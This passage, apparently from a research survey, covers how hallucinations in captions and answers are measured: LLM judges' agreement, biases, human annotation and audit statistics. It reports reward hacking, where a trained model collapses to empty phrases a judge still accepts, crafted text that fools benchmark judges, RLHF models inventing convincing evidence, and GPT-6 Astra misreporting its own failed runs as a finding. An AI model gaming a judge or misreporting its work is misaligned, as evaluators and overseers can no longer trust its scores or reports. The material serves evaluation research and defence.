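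In principle, an "other" category lets annotators record errors that aren't on the list, but their instructions were to use it sparingly. The definition of hallucination also covers only whether the text is correct, so leaving out the most important object in a picture never counts as an error.

### How often judges agree with people

Published agreement figures range from about 63% to 97%, partly because judges answer different questions in different studies. The high figures come from judging single answers. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 cases of possible hallucination about images. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

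Judges agree with people less often when they have to choose between two long texts. GPT-4o made the same choice as people in 62.8% of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons of image descriptions, but people agreed with each other in only 68.3%. The best of Mikhailov and colleagues' twelve judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, agreed with the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have matched the human verdict 66.0% of the time. Annotators often called a pair a tie, and judges did so far less often.

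*Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 84% of human-level agreement on hallucinations. This figure is the kappa between the model and people divided by the kappa between two people, not the share of verdicts that were right. If two people had a kappa of 0.75, the model's kappa with people would be 0.63.

The human verdicts can also be wrong or one-sided. Mikhailov and colleagues had one annotator label each pair and another person review the work, so they can't report how often two independent annotators would agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 judges on question answering, used three expert annotators for each of its 1,994 samples, but all the annotators were from North America.

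In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the researchers reconsidered existing hallucination labels after reading two models' reasons for their verdicts. Reading those reasons can help correct a bad label, but it can also pull people toward the models' view. Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges give coherent reasons for wrong verdicts. When people read only the reasons for a wrong verdict, they could identify that verdict in 87% of cases, and the reasons pointed to the correct one in 2%.

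### When 95% agreement hides most errors

When errors are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have an excellent agreement figure. The first two rows below are invented and describe 1,000 caption sentences, 60 of which contain an error. That is close to the 6.5% error rate Saito and colleagues found for GPT-5's captions. The last row gives GPT-5 mini's real results on TruthfulQA.

| Judge | Errors found | Errors missed | Correct text flagged | Correct text accepted | Agreement | Share of errors missed |
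|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 15 | 45 | 5 | 935 | 95.0% | 75% |
| Judge that never objects | 0 | 60 | 0 | 940 | 94.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 869 | 4 | 83 | 897 | 95.3% | 0.5% |

The cautious judge and GPT-5 mini agree with people almost equally, but the cautious judge misses three quarters of the errors, while GPT-5 mini misses almost none. In GPT-5 mini's test, 47% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rarely marked answers wrong would have scored badly.

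GPT-5 mini mainly made the opposite mistake, rejecting 8.5% of the correct answers. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong and its error rates stayed the same, it would find nearly all 20 but also reject about 83 correct answers, so about four out of five rejections would be false alarms. Studies of judges should therefore report separately how many errors a judge finds and how much correct text it rejects.

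### Ranking models is easier than finding errors

Cheng and colleagues collected more than 6,000 human votes on descriptions by 14 models and by people. They compared the votes with several automatic methods, including the older caption score METEOR and a rule that picks the longer description. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

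| Method | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, most unequal models | Agreement, closest models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.93 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.79 |
| Longer description wins | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.71 |

On single pairs, GPT-4o was only four points better than picking the longer text. Its ranking of the models was much better, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images. Suppose people prefer model A's description for 60% of images and model B's for 40%, and a judge makes the same choice 70% of the time, with its mistakes at random. The judge then prefers A for

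0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the images

In a test with 600 images, this puts A ahead about 97% of the time, although the judge gets three images in ten wrong. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. If a bias toward B's style also shifted five percentage points from A to B, A would win only 49% of the images, and a larger test would make the wrong ranking more likely. Cheng and colleagues measured such biases by comparing each model's win rate under a method with its win rate among people. The average difference was 4.4 points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR.

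A correct ranking doesn't show how often the best model hallucinates or which of its sentences are wrong. Saito and colleagues tested whether judges could identify the wrong sentences, using their human-labeled set. The detection score below is the percent chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing scores 50. Unlike an agreement figure, it doesn't depend on how rare errors are.

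| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-4 | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |

Judges were fairly good at finding the mistakes of ShareGPT, the oldest of these captioning models, but did much worse on the newest ones. None of the 21 models and versions tested as judges scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. The tests date from March 2026. Newer judges may do better, though newer captioning models may also make subtler mistakes.

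### Order, length and style

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the result. Mikhailov and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge without this bias would rarely choose the first position in both runs.

| Judge | First answer wins both times | Second answer wins both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
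| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of twelve judges | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Small models accounted for much of the average effect, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second answer. But even Claude Sonnet 4 changed about one verdict in eight when the answers switched order.

Judges also favor length somewhat more than people do. On average, they chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while annotators chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people did not differ when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but judges picked the longer answer 9.1 points more often when it was at least twice as long. Longer answers usually also contain more information, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't say how much of this difference comes from a preference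 for length itself.

The style of an answer affects a judge's verdict even when the judge only has to decide whether the answer is true. Most of the correct TruthfulQA answers that GPT-5 mini rejected were hedged or incompletely phrased, so a model could lose points for admitting uncertainty. Saito and colleagues found that judges tended to accept sentences from the beginning of a caption whether or not they were correct, even though the judges saw each sentence on its own. Since mistakes are rarer near the start of a caption, a judge may have learned to accept the kind of sentence that appears there.

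### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may give higher scores to its own output, but a strong model's output may also deserve them:

gap in scores = real difference in quality + self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates a judge's bias toward its own answers from a real difference in quality by comparing its scores for those answers with "gold" scores that stand in for true quality. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's 7, and the gold scores are also 8 and 7, the judge has no bias. If the gold score for its own answers is 7, the judge has overrated them by a point.

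Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether judges favor models from their own family, including themselves, using human annotators and unrelated judges as the standard. In nine of twelve judge-model pairings, the judge favored the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's bias toward answers by the much older GPT-4. Family ties don't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety, so judges seem to be more biased on more subjective criteria.

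A detailed rubric doesn't eliminate a language model judge's bias toward its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. The ratio reached 1.88 on coding tasks for outputs that the judges recognized as their own.

The strongest evidence against a general self-preference comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven rated their own selections above those of other models. But most judges scored strong models' selections high and weak models' selections low, and the weak models also scored their own low. After adjusting for this pattern, no significant self-preference remained. The judges still differed considerably, so the average could hide some that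 favor their own selections and others that disfavor them. Labels identifying whose work it was did bias the judges, which is a good reason to remove model names.

A model can also misjudge its own work when it has nothing to compare it with. Epoch AI, a research organization, tests models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra set an experiment's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

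Using a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them.

### Shared blind spots

An impartial judge can still accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. If a captioning model mistakes a man's dark hair for a cap, a judge that misreads the hair in the same way will confirm that he is wearing one.

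Saito and colleagues' detection scores show signs of this. Gemini-3-Pro was the best or second-best judge of every other model's captions, but it tied with one other judge for eleventh out of 21 on its own. All the judges struggled with those captions, which explains part of the drop in its score but not its fall in rank. Llama-4 shows the problem more clearly. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 were both better at finding errors in Llama-4's captions than in GPT-4o's or GPT-5's, while Llama-4 did worst on its own. The effect isn't universal, since GPT-5 remained the second-best judge of its own captions.

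Different models can also share mistakes. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one judge was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, usually by choosing a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Apart from two closely related versions of LLaMA, judges from the same family agreed about as much as judges from different families. These comparisons involved text, so they don't show how often models misread the same image.

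A judge that can't see an image may adopt the reading of the model it is judging. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a judge read only a question about an image and a vision-language model's written reasoning, then worked out the answer. On 250 sampled questions, its answer matched the model's 94.3% of the time, although the model was right only 75.9% of the time. The judge therefore repeated a wrong answer on at least 18% of the questions, since the model was wrong on 24.1% and the judge disagreed with it on only 5.7%.

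That setup suited the study, which checked whether the reasoning led to the answer, but it would be a poor test for hallucination. People who read the same text without the image chose the correct answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the judge.

### High scores for answers without content

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, could fool a judge. They entered it in three popular chatbot benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

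| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The text answered none of the questions, so human graders would have given it no credit. Text that simply tried to persuade the judge, for example by praising itself, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful text imitated the structure of the judge's own instructions, so the judge processed it as the material to be compared. This alone won 76.8% of comparisons after the length adjustment, and an automatic search for a better version raised that to 86.5%.

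Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this. Zheng and colleagues developed the text on a separate public set of questions, and it worked on all three benchmarks. But they needed to know the format of the judge's instructions and to query the judge many times.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges accept far simpler text. The judges received a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. Zhao and colleagues submitted ten very short responses, such as punctuation alone or a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. The table shows how often five judges accepted these responses on one set of general questions.

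| Judge | Average acceptance | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

All these rates should be zero. The strongest judges came close on this set, but o1 accepted one of the responses 10.8% of the time on a second set of questions. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. On the first set, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the responses 9.0% of the time on average, far less often than Qwen2.5-72B.

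### Training a model against a judge

Such text can appear without anyone designing it. Zhao and colleagues found it during an ordinary reinforcement learning run in which Qwen2.5-72B graded a model's answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and eventually the model wrote only an empty opening phrase. The judge kept accepting it, so the reward looked normal even though the model had stopped solving problems.

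This failure was easy to notice because the answers became so short. A captioning model might instead learn to write longer descriptions with fewer hedges, which could raise its score without making it more accurate. Training also can't correct an error that the judge shares. If the judge mistakes a man's dark hair for a cap, it scores a description that invents the cap at least as high as a correct one.

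### Which defenses work

Reference answers help the judge only a little. When GPT-4o received a human description along with the image, its agreement with people on single comparisons barely changed (62.7% with the description, 62.8% without), and its rank correlation with the human ranking of models rose from 0.93 to 0.94. A reference can clear up details that the judge can't make out, but it doesn't prevent trivial text from fooling the judge. Zhao and colleagues' judges were fooled even though they were all given the correct answer.

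Judges' mistakes aren't independent, so a majority vote helps less than it would if they were. With independent mistakes, five judges who are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options would reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time. On a scale that gives each possible verdict equal weight, Mikhailov and colleagues' best single judge scored 49.4, the majority vote of the top five scored 48.9, and the vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Majority voting also didn't reliably protect against trivial text. A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since the top five did about as well as the best single judge.

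Asking judges to explain their verdicts has mixed effects. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, it raised scores by an average of 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together and lowered them by 1.5 when they assessed each separately. Most of the gain came from three weak judges that gave more usable verdicts when asked for reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes made judges more likely to accept trivial responses. Leaving the question out of the prompt and giving the judge only the response and the reference helped substantially more.

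An evaluator can easily and effectively reduce order bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same. This doubles the number of judgments and, with judges like those in the study, leaves about a third of the comparisons without a clear winner.

Adjusting for length corrects one bias but can itself be exploited. The null model's text was short, so AlpacaEval 2.0's length adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Comparing answers of similar length makes the adjustment unnecessary, and in Mikhailov and colleagues' data it removed the judges' extra preference for longer answers when rating overall quality. But it would also exclude many pairs in which one description is better because it covers more.

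Training the judge on examples of bad answers has produced the strongest results so far. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that contained only the opening sentence of a solution, all marked wrong. Two judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten test responses on the general questions, although those responses weren't in the training data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90), so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

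Even after this training, the larger of the two judges still accepted some of the trivial responses about 5% of the time on the second set of questions. The training targeted empty openings, and Zhao and colleagues did not show that it would stop the structured text that fooled GPT-4. An evaluator can check for known weaknesses by submitting a few answers without content alongside the real ones. If any of the answers without content earns a good score, the judge's other scores need a closer look.

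## Human annotation

Researchers have tested most of the metrics and judges above against people's verdicts. But people overlook errors too, and the form they fill in limits which errors they can report.

### What each design records

Suppose a photograph shows a bareheaded man sitting alone on a bench, with nothing to suggest that he teaches, and a model writes "A teacher in a hat sits on a bench." The table shows what an annotator might record under four common designs.

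| Design | Possible record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the wrong words | "teacher", "in a hat" | anything the caption fails to mention |
| Tick error types (object, color, number, text) | object | the invented job |
| Rate the caption from 1 to 5 | 3 | which words are wrong |
| Choose the better of two captions | the other one | whether the winner also has errors |

The checklist has no category for invented jobs. An annotator can ignore "teacher" or count it as an object error, and either way it will look as if the model never invents jobs. Mickus and colleagues avoid this with broad categories and a written rule. Their annotators highlight "teacher" unless the image makes the job clear, for example by showing the man in front of a class.

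Annotators preserve the most detail when they mark the specific words that are wrong, called spans. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each mark has a start, an end, a category and sometimes a reason. These categories may also be too narrow, but a researcher can sort the marked words again later.

Annotators can't mark an omission in the model's text because the missing words aren't there, so they need a second text. Ananthram and colleagues had their annotators mark omissions in the museum's own description of the artwork. The annotators first mentally corrected the model's mistakes, so that calling a woman a man counted as a mistake but not also as an omission.

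Overall ratings can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect, so a model could improve its ratings while still getting many facts wrong.

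### Time and cost

Annotators can do simple checks in seconds. In *DreamRealm* (2026), professional annotators only decided whether an image supported a response, and discarded the cases they were unsure about. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a study of computer-generated images, software listed possible problems and annotators ticked the ones they saw. Ananthram and colleagues paid art history students $22 an hour either to compare two descriptions or to mark every mistake and omission in one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators checked claims from chatbot answers against evidence.

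| Task | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an image supports a response | 7 seconds | CNY 0.06 (under 1 US cent) |
| Tick problems in a generated image | 30–90 seconds | |
| Compare two descriptions of an artwork | 5 minutes | $1.83 |
| Mark mistakes and omissions in one description | 18 minutes | $6.60 |
| Check one claim from a chatbot's answer | | $7.50 |

The costs for artworks are based on annotators' hourly pay and exclude recruitment and training. Simpler pictures take less time to annotate. Cheng and colleagues' annotators, for example, needed 2.4 minutes to compare two descriptions of a web photograph.

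Long factual answers are the most expensive to check in full. TriQua, the claim splitter described earlier, extracted about 50 claims from each LongFact answer. At $7.50 per claim, checking one such answer would cost about $375.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators can agree on most sentences and still find different errors. Suppose they check the same 100 sentences and each marks 10 as wrong, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 sentences, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement they would reach by chance:

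kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator marked 10% of the sentences at random, both would mark a given sentence 1% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree almost perfectly. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should use a user's remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 199 of 200 comparisons, yet kappa was 0. One of them must have given the same verdict every time, which makes the agreement expected by chance 99.5%, equal to the observed agreement. On another question, both annotators gave a single verdict to all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A study of rare errors should therefore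 report the raw counts along with kappa.

Annotators agree moderately when they judge detailed image descriptions. Ananthram and colleagues measured agreement among students with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.51 when the students compared descriptions for mistakes, 0.46 for overall quality and 0.41 for omissions. The students' verdicts on mistakes correlated fairly well (0.73) with those of an expert who writes museum descriptions, but the correlation was only about 0.5 for omissions and overall quality.

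Kasner and colleagues point out that kappa doesn't suit freely marked spans, because it needs a fixed set of items and annotators choose their own. Researchers instead measure how much the marked text overlaps. In one of Mickus and colleagues' examples, a model describes a black sheep grazing. All three annotators marked something as invented, but one highlighted four short phrases, another two longer ones, and the third the whole answer. On average, the text that two of them both marked was only about 60% of the text that either marked. For translation errors, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 for the overlap between human annotators.

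Agreement on factual claims can be much higher once someone has found the evidence. In the fact-checking study, two additional annotators judged 50 claims, each from the passage the original annotators had used. Their verdicts matched each other and the original verdict for 94% of the claims. But the additional annotators didn't have to search, so this figure doesn't show whether they would have found the same evidence.

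People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two chatbot answers, then judged the same comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) measured how consistently annotators tagged errors in narration that describes films for blind viewers. Kappa was about 0.7 for awkward English wording but only 0.04, barely above chance, for missing context.

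### Ambiguity and mistakes

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because both readings are reasonable. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a system for tracing unsupported claims, reports finding both in a review of the claims on which annotators disagreed. Agreement was also lower on claims that annotators had marked as uncertain, so an "uncertain" option can help identify ambiguous cases.

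*MUCH* (2025), a collection of claims in several languages, allowed only the labels "factual" and "non-factual" because a "neutral" label had caused most of the disagreements. This probably improves agreement, but it forces annotators to give unclear claims a definite label. Neuhaus and Hein's separate "ambiguous" answer for POPE preserves more information.

Annotators can also disagree because only one of them found the relevant source. The fact-checking study accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" over one of "not enough information", because the first two come with evidence. Its automatic rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two additional annotators discussed the rest. Favoring the verdict with evidence makes sense when one person has missed a source, but it also favors an annotator who found a passage and misread it.

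### What people overlook

Even specialists miss errors in their own field. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), people with PhD-level expertise checked claims from long, AI-written research reports on questions they had posed themselves. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The experts judged only 60.8% of these correctly, although they knew the batch contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

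The researchers planted an error in four out of five test claims. The experts' overall score implies that they misjudged between 24% and 49% of the planted errors. The lower figure assumes they misjudged every sound claim, and the higher figure assumes they got every sound claim right. The researchers chose difficult errors, such as reversed causes and missing qualifiers, so these rates would probably be lower for simple facts.

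The annotators in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) corrected model-written captions that averaged 770 words. They reported that the drafts were surprisingly good but often contained subtle errors in prepositions. A reader can easily miss such an error in a fluent paragraph, such as when a caption says a dog is "behind the bench" but the dog is beside it.

Careful annotation can keep the overall rate of labeling errors low. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 of their annotated caption sentences and found 97% of the labels correct. But their annotators had found errors in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, so if the wrong labels were spread evenly across models, a 3% labeling error rate would be large relative to GPT-5's score.

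According to Huang and colleagues, annotators are more likely to miss errors in long reports because checking a whole report demands sustained attention. Length can also cause false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked spans contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source text. An evaluator can test for fatigue by planting errors near the beginning and end of a text and comparing how many of each annotators find.

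Confident wording also affects which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful check of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English.

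Annotators' first impressions of an answer also affect how they judge its errors. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked an answer as less factual when it answered the wrong question, although its facts were just as true. The crowdworkers seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

### Training on human approval

If people trust confident answers too much, training a model to win their approval could teach it to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, a model trained on human preferences. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

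Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to predict which answers people will approve and then rewards another for producing them. The study had two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Each of 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.
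- **Programming.** The model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes each time to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

The reading task used two rewards, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

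| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, human approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators weren't careless; on the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

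Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. In the reading task, the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

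Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming did not return. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy but may not fully explain the original gaming. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

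The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from those models, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. It may be more relevant when raters can't check an answer, for instance when a caption describes details too small for them to see.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that ratings and misleading language both rose after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric became more common.

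### Annotators who use AI

A human check is no longer independent if the annotator asks a language model for the answer, because that model may fail in the same ways as the captioning model.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used language models to write summaries. More recent figures depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They suspected AI use if participants copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text repeatedly, or said they had used AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

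These figures are estimates because nobody knows for certain who used AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of Prolific respondents reported using AI for open-ended questions, far more than Xu and Malkin's 8%.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 4 of 50 people to none, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to roughly 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were then low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

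All these studies concern written answers, and people may use AI less when marking errors. AI use would also be harder to detect in that task, because a ticked box has no writing style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers had noticed AI use in their own studies, and the most common clue was an AI-like writing style (63.6%).

### Which remedies help

Screening annotators with a sample task is a sensible first step. The study of overconfident models tested 15 people per language, shortlisted the 6 most accurate and used 3 of them. It also asked Mandarin speakers for a handwritten sentence to keep out bots. Even so, individual annotators matched the group's labels only 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. Formal expertise isn't enough either, given Huang and colleagues' figure of 60.8%.

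A second independent pass helps when annotators notice different errors. In the example of 100 sentences, combining both sets of marks gives 15 suspected errors instead of 10. The second annotator shouldn't see the first one's marks, and someone needs to review the suspected errors that only one of them marked. Errors that both annotators missed will still be missing from the combined set.

The largest measured gain came from having people review a model's objections. After the experts' first attempt, Huang and colleagues had AI agents check the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the existing label, it submitted evidence, and an expert decided which answer was better supported. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of this gain may reflect the agents' own accuracy, and the experts also had more chances to get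 each claim right.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied a similar division of work in code review. Model critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated "flawless".

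Access to tools also affects annotation quality. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI annotators with fact-checking tools matched the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators. The paper suggests that time and fatigue may have limited the human annotators.

Giving annotators a model's labels before they start saves time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), this cut the average time to label a video by about 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. But annotators may then check only what the model has listed. It is safer to have them mark the text first and then show them the model's suggestions.

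An open "other error" field takes little effort and can reveal errors that a checklist lacks. *ImagenWorld* lets annotators type in a problem or draw a box around it if the software didn't list it. To improve the checklist, someone has to read the entries and turn recurring ones, such as invented jobs, into new categories. Annotators then need to recheck the earlier texts, or the new type of error will seem to have appeared only when the form changed.

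## Estimating how many errors a metric misses

Suppose a metric checks 10,000 sentences from image captions and flags 1,200 of them (12%) as wrong. Some of the 1,200 are false alarms, and some of the other 8,800 contain errors that the metric missed. People can estimate both numbers by checking a few hundred sentences, but only if they sample randomly from both the flagged and the unflagged sentences.

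### Which sentences to check

Checking only the flagged sentences can't show how many errors the metric misses. If people check 100 of the 1,200 flagged sentences and find that 62 are really wrong, the metric has caught about 744 errors and raised about 456 false alarms. These estimates would be the same whether the other 8,800 sentences contained no errors or 2,000.

To estimate how many errors a metric misses, people have to check a random sample of the sentences that passed. If they check 400 of 8,800 such sentences and find 8 errors, the rate is 2%, which suggests about 176 missed errors in total, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 340.

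With a closed-vocabulary metric, the sample must also include text in which the metric recognized nothing.

| Text that people check | Errors they can find |
|---|---|
| Mentions that the metric flagged | false alarms only |
| Listed objects that it accepted | a goose called a duck, or parsley labeled as broccoli |
| Whole sentences, including those without a listed object | invented hats, wrong colors, wrong positions |

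A low error rate among the passed sentences doesn't prove that the metric works. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns choosing AI answers for human review, gives the relationship:

error rate among unflagged items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share flagged)

If 9.3% of a model's sentences are wrong and the metric catches 80% of the wrong ones while flagging 12% of all sentences, 2.1% of the unflagged sentences are wrong. If only 1% of another model's sentences are wrong, a program that flags 12% of them at random leaves 1% of the unflagged sentences wrong. The random program's figure is lower only because the second model made fewer errors to begin with.

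### When the audit finds no errors

Finding nothing in a sample of n items doesn't mean there is nothing to find. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If people check 100 passed sentences and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 264 errors among the 8,800. To bring that upper limit below 50 errors, they would have to check about 530 sentences and find no errors.

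The rule assumes a random sample, independent items and a checker who notices every error. If the checker notices only 60% of errors, the limit for 100 clean sentences rises from 3% to about 5%. Sentences from the same caption aren't fully independent, so 100 sentences from 5 captions support a weaker conclusion than 100 sentences from 100 different captions.

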